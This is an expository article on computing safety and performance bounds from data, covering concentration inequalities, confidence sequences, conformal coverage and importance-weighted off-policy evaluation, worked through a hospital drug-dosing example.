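# Safety guarantees computed from the actual dataset in offline reinforcement learning and conformal prediction

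## What a dataset-specific safety guarantee is

A dataset-specific safety guarantee is a bound, computed from the actual dataset, on how much harm a system will do or how well it will perform. The more informative the data, the tighter the bound. Most of the methods come from offline reinforcement learning, which deals with systems that make sequences of decisions, and conformal prediction, which puts error margins around a trained model's predictions.

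A dataset-specific safety guarantee is typically used to decide whether to replace a current rule with a new one. Suppose a hospital has years of records from its current rule for dosing a drug, and its analysts have written a new rule that they expect to work better. Testing the new rule on patients could injure them, so the analysts have to evaluate it using the existing records. The hospital sets a harm limit (at most 3% of patients may have a severe reaction) and an accepted error rate (5%). The analysts then compute an upper bound on the rate of severe reactions under the new rule. If the bound is below 3%, the hospital may adopt the new rule; otherwise it keeps the old one. The bound, together with its error rate, is called a certificate.

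The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, also lets the user choose a performance floor and an error rate. The probability that it returns a policy that performs below the floor is at most that error rate. *SNPL* (2025) describes a more recent version that uses several safety measures and keeps the existing policy unless some candidate passes on all of them.

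The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions over time. A policy is a rule that maps each situation, or state, to an action or to probabilities over actions. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the record of states, actions and rewards from start to finish, which here covers one patient's stay. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount on later ones, and a policy's performance is its average return. Cost is the same kind of sum with harm in place of reward. In the simplest case it is 1 if the patient has a severe reaction and 0 if not, so the expected cost is the share of patients harmed. The policy that produced the logs is the behaviour policy, and the one being considered for deployment is the target policy. Offline reinforcement learning, which Jiang and Xie (2025) survey in *Offline Reinforcement Learning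 in Large State Spaces*, uses only such logs, with no further interaction with patients, users or anything else the system acts on. Conformal prediction starts from a trained model and a calibration set, a batch of labelled cases held out of training. It uses the calibration set to fix a threshold, then gives each new case a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

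### Three kinds of bound

Papers in this area use "worst-case", "instance-dependent" and "data-dependent" for bounds that differ in a way that is important to the hospital. To illustrate the difference with simple arithmetic, suppose the hospital has already run the new rule on 1,000 volunteers, and 10 of them (1%) had a severe reaction. The hospital wants an upper bound on the true reaction rate, with at most a 5% chance that the bound is too low.

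A worst-case bound holds for every problem in some class, so it must be wide enough for the hardest one. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent costs between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the observed mean by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. With 1,000 patients and $\delta = 0.05$, that margin is 3.9 percentage points. Added to the observed harm rate of 1%, it gives a bound of 4.9%, so the new rule fails the hospital's 3% limit. The margin would be the same if 500 of the patients had reacted, because it has to cover the case where outcomes vary most, a drug that harms half of all patients, even though the hospital's data look nothing like that.

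The size of an instance-dependent bound depends on the problem at hand. Bernstein's inequality gives such a bound, with margin $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)/n} + \ln(1/\delta)/(3n)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the true variance of the cost. If the true harm rate is 1%, the variance is 0.0099, the margin shrinks to 0.9 points, and the bound is 1.9%. But the analysts don't know $\sigma^2$, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, and $p$ is what the hospital is trying to find out. The inequality still explains why rare harms are easier to bound than common ones.

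An a posteriori bound has no unknown quantity left in it once the data are in. The empirical Bernstein bound is one: as Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) put it in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, it replaces the unknown true variance with the variance of the sample. The price is a somewhat larger correction, since the sample variance may itself be too low. For the 1,000 volunteers the margin comes to 1.7 points and the bound to 2.7%, which passes. (For plain yes-or-no outcomes an exact binomial calculation does better still, at about 1.7%. The general formula earns its keep when costs take values in between or carry weights.)

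The same 1,000 patients give 4.9%, which keeps the old rule in place, and 2.7%, which lets the new one run. They also give 1.9%, but using that figure cannot be justified. The labels overlap because Hoeffding's bound is also computable, though its margin does not adapt to the data.

In offline reinforcement learning the gap between "depends on the instance" and "can be computed" is much easier to miss, because the formulas are longer. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, review a bound on how far a learned policy falls short of the best one. Its main term is

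$$\sum_{h}\sum_{(s,a)} d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_h+V^*_{h+1})}{n\, d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}}$$

The sum runs over time steps $h$ and over the pairs of state $s$ and action $a$ that the behaviour policy can reach. For each pair, $d_h^{\pi^*}$ is the probability that the best policy visits it, $d_h^{\mu}$ is the probability that the behaviour policy does, and the variance measures how unpredictable the reward and the future are from there. The formula separates two sources of difficulty, a noisy environment and logs that rarely cover what the best policy does. It also implies that in a deterministic environment the error shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the hospital knows neither the best policy nor the true variances, so it can't turn the formula into a percentage.

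A bound called "data-dependent" cannot always be computed from the dataset either. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use the term for a bound equal to twice the expected uncertainty penalty along the optimal policy's trajectories. An analyst can compute the penalty at any given state and action from the dataset, but not its expectation, which is over trajectories of an unknown policy in an unknown environment. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) also gives a "data-dependent bound", which contains, for every logged state and action, the ratio of the optimal policy's visit probability to the behaviour policy's. Worst-case bounds can have the same problem. One of the optimal worst-case rates that Yin and colleagues give depends on the smallest probability with which the behaviour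 policy visits any reachable state and action, which a team with only logs would have to estimate or assume.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) distinguishes "empirical" bounds from "oracle" bounds. An empirical bound gives a numerical certificate, for example that the error is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. An oracle bound gives no certificate because it compares the learned predictor with the best one available, whose error is unknown. Alquier still considers oracle bounds useful, because a certificate of 0.12 doesn't show whether more data would improve it, and oracle bounds can help answer that question. They are useful for deciding what data to collect or which method to try, but the hospital needs a numerical certificate to decide whether to deploy.

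### What the error rate means

The error rate $\delta$ is the largest probability, over repeated draws of the dataset, that the procedure issues a false bound. If 1,000 hospitals each recruit their own 1,000 volunteers for the same drug and run the same formula at $\delta = 0.05$, then on average at most 50 will compute a bound below the true harm rate. Once a particular hospital has computed its bound of 2.7%, that bound is either true or false.

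The 5% applies to the procedure before the data arrive, and reading it as the chance that this particular 2.7% is wrong is a natural mistake. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mistake the fundamental confidence fallacy and gives a counterexample. A procedure takes two observations of some continuous quantity and reports an interval for the mean. If the first observation is larger than the second, the interval is all real numbers; if not, it is empty. Before the data arrive, the interval has a 50% chance of containing the true mean, but afterwards anyone can see whether it does.

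A similar procedure for safety ignores the patient data and rolls a twenty-sided die. It prints "harm is at most 0%" on a one and "harm is at most 100%" on anything else. For any drug that carries some risk, the error rate is 5%, as required, but every certificate that could lead to deployment is false. No one would use this procedure, but it meets the definition, so the definition alone can't justify reading $\delta$ as the probability that a given certificate is false. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that calculating that probability requires a prior distribution, meaning assumptions about how likely different harm rates were before anyone saw the data.

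$\delta$ supports a policy for how to act. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, wrote that the user decides to behave as if the true value were in the interval, and that this decision has nothing to do with belief. A regulator who requires $\delta = 0.05$ from every applicant can expect at most one false certificate in twenty over the long run, even if every applicant has a different drug. Even so, the misreading persists. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found studies that presented ambiguous or questionable statements about confidence intervals as correct. One, from 1999, described the interval as the range where the true mean "is likely to reside".

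The error rate belongs to the whole procedure, so it has to account for everything the analysts do with the data. Suppose they test 20 candidate dosing rules on the same data and keep the one with the fewest reactions. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover that rule, because it requires a rule fixed in advance. Alquier gives the standard correction of replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$ for $M$ candidates. With 20 candidates and 1,000 patients, the margin grows from 3.9 to 5.5 points. Analysts who skip the correction get a smaller margin, but their error rate may be well above the 5% they report.

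### Two meanings of "coverage"

Statistical coverage, the central quantity in conformal prediction, is the probability that an interval or prediction set contains the true value. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) formally defines the usual procedure. With 99 calibration cases and a 95% target, the method scores the model's error on each case and takes the 95th smallest score as its threshold. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer whose score is at or below that threshold. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines as meaning that reordering all the cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (leaving ties aside), so the set contains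 the true answer at least 95% of the time.

The 95% coverage guarantee is an average in two respects. First, it averages over patients, so coverage of 97% for nine-tenths of them and 77% for the remaining tenth would satisfy it. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) distinguishes this marginal coverage from the stronger conditional coverage, which must hold for each type of input separately. Second, it averages over draws of the calibration set. The 5% is therefore a miss rate for one new prediction, usually written $\alpha$, and differs from the error rate $\delta$ of a bound on harm.

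Data coverage is a separate concept. It describes how well the logs include the situations and actions that the target policy will produce. In Jiang and Xie's basic version, the behaviour policy must have some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take in the same state. Yin and colleagues rank the common assumptions by strength. The strongest requires the behaviour policy to visit every reachable state and action. A much weaker one requires it to visit only the states and actions that one optimal policy visits. Even this weaker assumption can fail, as in their example of a mediocre doctor who always gives a certain kind of patient the same treatment. Even with infinitely many of that doctor's records, we could not learn how the alternative treatment would have done.

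The literature uses "coverage" in both senses. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), a "coverage gap" is a shortfall in statistical coverage, such as 91% where the target was 95%. Jin and colleagues use "insufficient coverage of the dataset" to mean missing data. Neither kind of coverage guarantees the other. The bound "harm is at most 100%" has perfect statistical coverage without any data, while a bound computed from an incorrect formula can fail even with excellent data coverage. Still, many bounds for an untried policy have their stated statistical coverage only on the assumption that data coverage is adequate.

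### Two questions for any certificate

Before acting on a certificate, the hospital has to check whether the bound is tight enough to support a decision, and often it isn't. Thomas and colleagues compared several 95% lower bounds on the same 100,000 trajectories from a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. They scaled the return to lie between 0 and 1, and the average estimate was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is true but vacuous, because the return was already known to be at least 0. Their own method gave 0.154, which is high enough for a team that requires a return of at least 0.15 but not for one that requires 0.18. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends deploying only when the computed certificate is within the tolerance, and abstaining where data coverage is poor until more data arrive.

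The other question is whether the assumptions behind the bound hold for these data. This is harder to check, because a vacuous bound is easy to spot but a failed assumption may not show in the number. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that the 95% in a confidence interval is a long-run frequency only if all the assumptions used to compute it are correct. Steier gives an example from reinforcement learning, where bounds that assume rewards and transitions are linear in known features can produce "misleading confidence" when someone applies them to arbitrary features from a deep network. The hospital's 2.7% relies on the assumption that the volunteers react to the drug as its future patients will. If the volunteers were mostly under 50 and the patients are mostly over 70, the true rate could be far higher, and the formula would still return 2.7%.

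## Using the sample's variance to tighten a bound

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample's variance, which lowered the hospital's figure from 4.9% under Hoeffding's bound to 2.7%. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) proved the version that most later work uses.

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent costs between 0 and $b$, with observed average $\bar X$ and true mean $\mu$. Each of these upper bounds on $\mu$ is false with probability at most $\delta$:

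$$\text{Hoeffding:}\quad \bar X + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$$\text{Bernstein:}\quad \bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{b\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}$$

$$\text{Empirical Bernstein:}\quad \bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the true variance and $V$ is the sample variance, $\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^2$. Because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, cutting it from 5% to 0.5% raises the hospital's Hoeffding margin only from 3.9 to 5.1 points. But halving a margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ takes four times as many patients.

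Hoeffding's margin is Bernstein's first term with the variance set to $b^2/4$, the largest the range allows. Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance instead and adds a term that shrinks as $1/n$. The upper bound is false only when the observed average falls below the true mean by more than the margin. If most costs are high and a few are much lower, large shortfalls are more common than a normal curve with the same variance predicts, and the extra term covers the difference. The first term alone would be enough for rare yes-or-no harms, but the inequality needs the extra term because it has to hold for every distribution of costs within the range.

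### What it costs to estimate the variance

Because the sample variance may be too low, Maurer and Pontil first prove a bound on the standard deviation itself. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sigma \le \sqrt{V} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

This works because the smaller the true variance, the less likely the sample variance $V$ is to fall a given distance below it. The proof splits the error rate equally between this bound and Bernstein's inequality, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(2/\delta)$. Substituting the upper bound on $\sigma$ into Bernstein's first term gives the same square root with $V$ in place of $\sigma^2$, plus about $2\ln(2/\delta)/n$. Adding this 2 to the $\frac{1}{3}$ in Bernstein's second term gives $\frac{7}{3}$, so not knowing the variance makes the coefficient of the $1/n$ term seven times as large and the logarithm slightly larger.

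Having to estimate the variance widens the hospital's margin considerably. The sample standard deviation is 0.099, but the upper bound on the true standard deviation is nearly double that, at 0.185. With the true variance, Bernstein's inequality would give a margin of 0.77 points from the first term and 0.10 from the second. The empirical version gives 0.86 from each. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, describes the overall loss from using the estimate as relatively small, which is right for large samples with moderate variance. But when harms are rare, the first term is tiny, so the second can make up half the margin or more.

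The empirical Bernstein bound can be worse than Hoeffding's. With 1,000 patients and $\delta = 0.05$, it is tighter only if fewer than about 14% or more than about 86% of them react. If half of them reacted, its margin would be 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for Hoeffding's. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies both bounds to test runs of trained policies, likewise predicts that empirical Bernstein will be tighter when a policy is reliable and its returns cluster together.

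The range $b$ also has less effect on the empirical Bernstein bound than on Hoeffding's because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, empirical Bernstein divides it by $n$ and Hoeffding's inequality divides it by $\sqrt n$. But the empirical Bernstein lower bound was still vacuous, at −129,703, on their hill-climbing car data, where importance weights put the possible range in the billions.

### One dataset and two harm limits

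When each outcome is simply harm or no harm, the hospital can skip these general formulas. The number of harmful episodes (an episode is one complete run, here one patient) then follows a binomial distribution, which depends only on $n$ and the harm rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound, from 1934, is the largest harm rate that the observed count doesn't rule out. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer reactions in 1,000 patients would be about 12%, so 1.5% remains plausible. At 2% the chance would be about 1%. The bound is the rate $u$ at which it is exactly 5%:

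$$\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{1000}{i}u^i(1-u)^{1000-i}=0.05,$$

which gives about 1.7%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the two-sided version of this calculation to certify the failure rate of trained reinforcement learning policies whose inner workings the tester can't see.

| Method | Upper bound, 10 harmed of 1,000 | 3% limit | 2% limit | Upper bound, none harmed of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4.9% | keep old rule | keep old rule | 3.9% |
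| Empirical Bernstein | 2.7% | deploy | keep old rule | 0.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.7% | deploy | deploy | 0.3% |

Two of the methods allow the hospital to deploy with a 3% limit, but only one does with a 2% limit. Hoeffding's inequality can't support deployment at either limit, even if no patient reacts, because its margin alone is 3.9 percentage points. A refusal may therefore result from the choice of formula rather than the drug's risk.

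The hospital should still choose its formula before it sees the data, since trying several formulas until one passes can push the error rate above 5%. For yes-or-no harm, Clopper-Pearson is a better choice than Hoeffding's. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's, so Hoeffding's only advantage is a simpler formula. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on small evaluations of language models, describes Clopper-Pearson as exact but often conservative. Counts are whole numbers, so the actual error rate is usually somewhat below 5%.

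A hospital can also use the exact bound to plan a trial. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows that the bound is at or below a limit exactly when the chance of seeing the observed count or fewer would be at most $\delta$ if the true rate equaled that limit. With 1,000 patients and a 2% limit, at most 12 may react. A drug with a true rate of 1%, half the limit, would pass about 79% of the time, so the hospital knows before recruiting anyone that such a drug still has about one chance in five of failing.

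### Sample sizes for rare harms

Some harms are so severe that the limit must be far lower, say 1 in 10,000. If no harm occurs in $n$ episodes, the exact upper bound on the probability of harm is $1-\delta^{1/n}$. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same bound for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text. At $\delta = 0.05$ the bound is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Getting the exact bound below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 episodes without harm.

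The empirical Bernstein bound needs 86,075 episodes. When nothing harmful happens, the sample variance is zero, so the variance term vanishes and only the $1/n$ term remains, about $8.6/n$. Hoeffding's inequality needs roughly 150 million episodes because its margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ even when every outcome is the same.

These figures all assume that the test produces no harmful episodes. A single harmful episode raises the exact requirement to about 47,400 episodes. A safe system can easily have one in a long test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, a run of 29,956 episodes has only a 22% chance of being free of harm. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is still only 74%. A team that wants a good chance of certifying a system therefore needs either a much longer test or a system many times safer than the limit requires.

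Tests of AI models are usually much shorter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines public sets of prompts that testers use to try to elicit harmful answers from language models. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in one set, AdvBench, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The same result on the largest set in the review, which has 2,100 prompts, would give a bound of 1 in 701. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench, so a perfect score is weak evidence about harms that rare. The 0.57% bound may still be enough for a minor harm.

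### Bounds from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, bound the mean of costs that can take any value within a range. They imagine a gambler who bets against possible values of the mean. If the gambler wins a lot of money betting against a value, that value is probably wrong.

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether it can rule out a harm rate of 2%. The analysts start with an imaginary \$1 and bet that the true rate is lower. Their money grows by 1% for each unharmed patient and shrinks by 49% for each harmed one. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the game is fair, because a 98% chance of gaining 1% balances a 2% chance of losing 49%. If the rate is above 2%, they lose money on average. With 990 patients unharmed and 10 harmed, they end with $1.01^{990}\times 0.51^{10}$, or about \$22.60.

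To see why this is evidence, suppose 1,000 hospitals play the same game with a drug whose true rate is 2%. Their expected average at the end is \$1, and none of them can go below zero. So on average at most 50 of them can finish with \$20 or more, since otherwise the expected average would exceed \$1. A hospital that rules out 2% only when it has at least \$20 (that is, $1/\delta$) therefore does so wrongly at most 5% of the time.

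To get a bound, the analysts play a separate game against every possible rate $m$. After $t$ patients the money in that game is

$$K_t(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i\,(m-X_i)\bigr),$$

where the stake $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-m)$, so that the money never becomes negative. The example used $\lambda_i = 0.5$ throughout. With that stake in every game, the largest rate that survives is 1.98%, which just passes the 2% limit. Playing thousands of games doesn't raise the error rate, because only the game against the true rate can wrongly exclude it.

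The size of the stake affects how tight the bound is. With a stake of 0.25 the analysts would finish the 2% game with \$8.39, too little to rule out 2%, and with a stake of 0.9 they would finish with two cents. They can't try several stakes on the data and keep the best, but each stake may depend on the patients seen so far. For a fixed sample size and a two-sided interval, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/(n\hat\sigma^2)}$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the variance from earlier patients only, and they cap the stake to avoid losing everything. The analysts then bet half the money that the mean is above $m$ and half that it is below. A poor variance estimate can widen the interval but can't make the guarantee fail, so this method doesn't have to reserve part of the error rate for the variance, whereas Maurer and Pontil's does.

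### Looking at the data more than once

The bounds for a fixed sample size aren't valid if the hospital stops when the results look good. Suppose the limit and the true reaction rate are both 3%, so any upper bound below 3% is false. The hospital computes the Clopper-Pearson bound after 99 patients and again after 157. The first bound is below 3% if no patient has reacted, and the second if at most one has. Each check alone has an error rate just under 5%, but the chance that at least one gives a false bound is about 7.5%, and this chance would approach 100% with unlimited checks.

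Betting avoids this problem because of an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If a gambler plays a fair game without borrowing, the probability of *ever* reaching $1/\delta$ times the starting money is at most $\delta$. For example, suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and gamblers start with \$1 and stop if they reach \$20. Stopping doesn't make a fair game favourable, so their expected final amount is still \$1, and at most 5% of them can ever reach \$20.

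The hospital can therefore update its bound after every patient. It can stop as soon as the bound falls below the limit, or recruit more patients if it hasn't. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call this series of intervals a confidence sequence. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval in it contains the true mean, whereas an ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only at one planned sample size. This stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. With the stakes Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest for open-ended monitoring, the intervals shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$ instead of $1/\sqrt t$.

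### How tight the newer bounds are

A natural baseline is the textbook interval from the normal approximation, which at 95% extends $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ to each side of the average. For large samples, Maurer and Pontil's two-sided interval extends about $2.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, and an improved empirical Bernstein interval by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extends about $2.72\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. Bernstein's inequality would give this second width if the variance were known, a property that *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) calls asymptotic sharpness. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) proved in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* that the betting interval becomes narrower than existing empirical Bernstein intervals.

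The normal approximation is too risky to use for safety, at least with small samples. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared two-sided 95% intervals for outcomes with three possible values (0, ½ and 1), such as no harm, moderate harm and severe harm. For each method, he calculated the lowest coverage over 3,321 possible distributions and the average interval width.

| Method | Lowest coverage, n = 10 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 | Mean width, n = 10 | Mean width, n = 30 |
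|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| Student's t | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.451 | 0.251 |
| Normal approximation | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.378 | 0.237 |

The betting method's proven coverage is at least 95%; the 94.6% figure comes from numerical approximation. The bottom two methods fail so badly because a small sample often contains no harm. The sample variance is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 0. By contrast, with 10 observations the $1/n$ term in empirical Bernstein is larger than the entire range, so the interval is vacuous.

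The narrowest valid bound in the table comes from a test that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. For an upper bound, the analyst adds one imaginary observation with the worst possible cost, then averages all $n+1$ values using random weights that sum to 1. The bound is the 95th percentile of that average across the random weightings. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) proposed this bound when its validity was still a conjecture, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it valid in 2026. For yes-or-no outcomes it equals the Clopper-Pearson bound, so the hospital's 1.7% stays the same. It also gives similar precision for graded costs.

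Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) proved in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that for large samples, Gaffke's interval is as narrow as the one from the normal approximation. In their simulations with 1,000 observations of an event with probability 10%, its average width was 3.8 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for the normal approximation. It was also narrower than four recent competitors on all five distributions they tried, though each comparison averaged over only five simulated datasets.

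Betting methods have also improved. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, noticed that standard strategies can reach the target and then lose the money by continuing to bet. Their gambler recalculates each stake from the number of observations left and the factor by which the money still has to grow, and stops on reaching the target. Applying this change to the bets behind Hoeffding's inequality never widened the interval and sometimes narrowed it. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, found that the STaR-Bets interval still levels off above the normal width. They designed stakes that reach that width. In their simulations, the new interval was narrower than the STaR-Bets interval on every distribution once the sample was large enough, and was competitive with Gaffke's. A randomized version was narrower than both,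 but two hospitals using it on identical data could reach different decisions.

Other work extends the empirical Bernstein approach to new quantities. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) bounds the variance itself, and *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) covers matrices as well as single numbers.

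### What all these bounds require

All of these methods need independent data, or something close to it. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 episodes were ten stays each by 100 patients, and all ten reactions happened to one patient with an allergy. If a patient either always reacts or never does, the evidence amounts to one person harmed out of 100, and the exact upper bound rises from 1.7% to 4.7%. Texts by the same author can cause the same problem for the detector in *Two Conformal Constructions*. Independence is easier to arrange in a simulator, where *CORE-RL* draws a fresh starting state and fresh random disturbances for every episode.

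The betting bounds need only a weaker martingale condition, which is that the expected cost of the next episode, given everything seen so far, is always $\mu$. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that their guarantee holds even if an adversary sees the stakes and then chooses the distribution of the next cost, as long as its mean is $\mu$. Gaffke's interval doesn't have this guarantee. The martingale condition also fails, however, if the doctors become more careful after each bad reaction, because the expected cost then changes.

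The assumed range must also be correct, and the data can't confirm that it is. Suppose the hospital scores harm from 0 to 1 and ordinary reactions contribute 0.01 to the mean, but 1 patient in 2,000 suffers an injury that should count as 100. The true mean is then about 0.06. In 61% of trials with 1,000 patients, no such injury occurs, and even Hoeffding's bound is about 0.049, below the true mean. Recording harm as yes or no ensures the range is correct, but it counts a rash the same as a death.

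Finally, the episodes have to come from the same distribution of patients, doses and conditions that will occur when the new rule is in use. More data can't correct a mismatch, because a larger sample of the wrong patients only tightens the bound around the wrong harm rate.

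## Bounding an untried policy from logged trajectories

So far, the hospital's bounds have come from volunteers who took the drug under the new rule. More often, a hospital has only the records of patients it treated under the old rule. Those records can be enough if the old rule sometimes led to the same treatment as the new one would. Analysts count some patients more heavily than others, so the mix of treatments matches what the new rule would produce.

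Suppose each patient gets a single dose. The old rule picks the high dose at random for 20% of patients and the low dose for the rest, and the new rule would pick the high dose at random for 80%. In the records of 1,000 patients treated under the old rule, 180 of the 200 on the high dose recovered, as did 400 of the 800 on the low dose. The new rule is four times as likely to choose the high dose and a quarter as likely to choose the low dose, so each high-dose patient counts as four and each low-dose patient as a quarter. That makes 720 + 100 = 820 weighted recoveries. The estimated recovery rate is therefore 82% under the new rule, compared with 58% under the old one.

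The multipliers 4 and ¼ are importance weights. When a patient gets a series of doses, the weight is the product of the ratios for each decision. Multiplying it by the return $R(\tau)$ of the trajectory $\tau$ gives the importance-weighted return,

$$X = R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the target policy and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. The product equals the probability of the whole trajectory under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. Both probabilities depend on how patients respond to each dose, which nobody knows. But a patient in a given state responds to a given dose in the same way whichever rule chose it, so those unknown factors cancel. The analysts need only the probabilities with which each rule picks its actions.

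The average of $X$ over trajectories from the old rule is

$$\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid\pi)\,R(\tau),$$

which is the new rule's performance. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but only if the old rule has some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. If the old rule never gave the high dose, all 1,000 patients would be on the low dose with a weight of 0.2, and the estimated recovery rate would be 10% instead of 82%. As Thomas and colleagues show, a missing action can only make the average too low when returns can't be negative, so a lower bound on performance stays valid. A direct estimate of harm would also come out too low, which is much more dangerous.

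### How weights grow with the number of decisions

With ten daily doses instead of one, a patient who gets the high dose every day has a weight of $4^{10}$, or about a million. About 11% of patients would get that treatment under the new rule, but only one in ten million gets it under the old one. A hospital with 1,000 records will almost certainly have no such patient, and its estimate will usually be far too low.

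Thomas (2015) measured this in his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid world where the old policy moved in one of four directions at random for up to 100 steps. The largest possible weight was about $8.9\times10^{59}$. In 500,000 trajectories, the largest weighted return was 68, and about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero. The average weighted return was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimal places. With only a few trajectories, most estimates would have been too low and an occasional one much too high.

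Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. If no action is more than $C$ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C^H$, where $H$ is the number of decisions. With $C=4$, each extra decision can quadruple the data requirement. The problem goes away only if the two policies are very similar. For example, if $C$ is 1.01, the weight can't exceed about 2.7 after 100 decisions. Jiang and Xie also point out that asymptotic results, which describe what happens as the dataset grows without limit, hide the factor $C^H$.

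Analysts can reduce the variation by weighting each reward separately. A reward on day three can't depend on the dose on day four, so its weight includes only the first three ratios. This helps when rewards arrive throughout the trajectory, but not when the only reward depends on whether the patient survives to the end.

### Capping the large values

The high-confidence off-policy evaluation method of Thomas and colleagues turns weighted returns into a lower bound on performance, as follows:

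1. Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and compute the weighted return of every trajectory.
2. Set aside one twentieth of the trajectories. For each possible cap $c$, use their average and variance to predict the lower bound that the other trajectories would give, and pick the cap with the highest prediction.
3. In the remaining nineteen twentieths, replace every weighted return above $c$ with $c$.
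4. Apply the empirical Bernstein bound to these capped values, with $c$ as their range.

Capping can only reduce a value, so the true mean of the capped values is no higher than the new policy's performance, and any lower bound on that mean is also a lower bound on the performance. The returns must not be negative, because a large weight on a negative return would give a large negative value, which a cap on high values doesn't limit.

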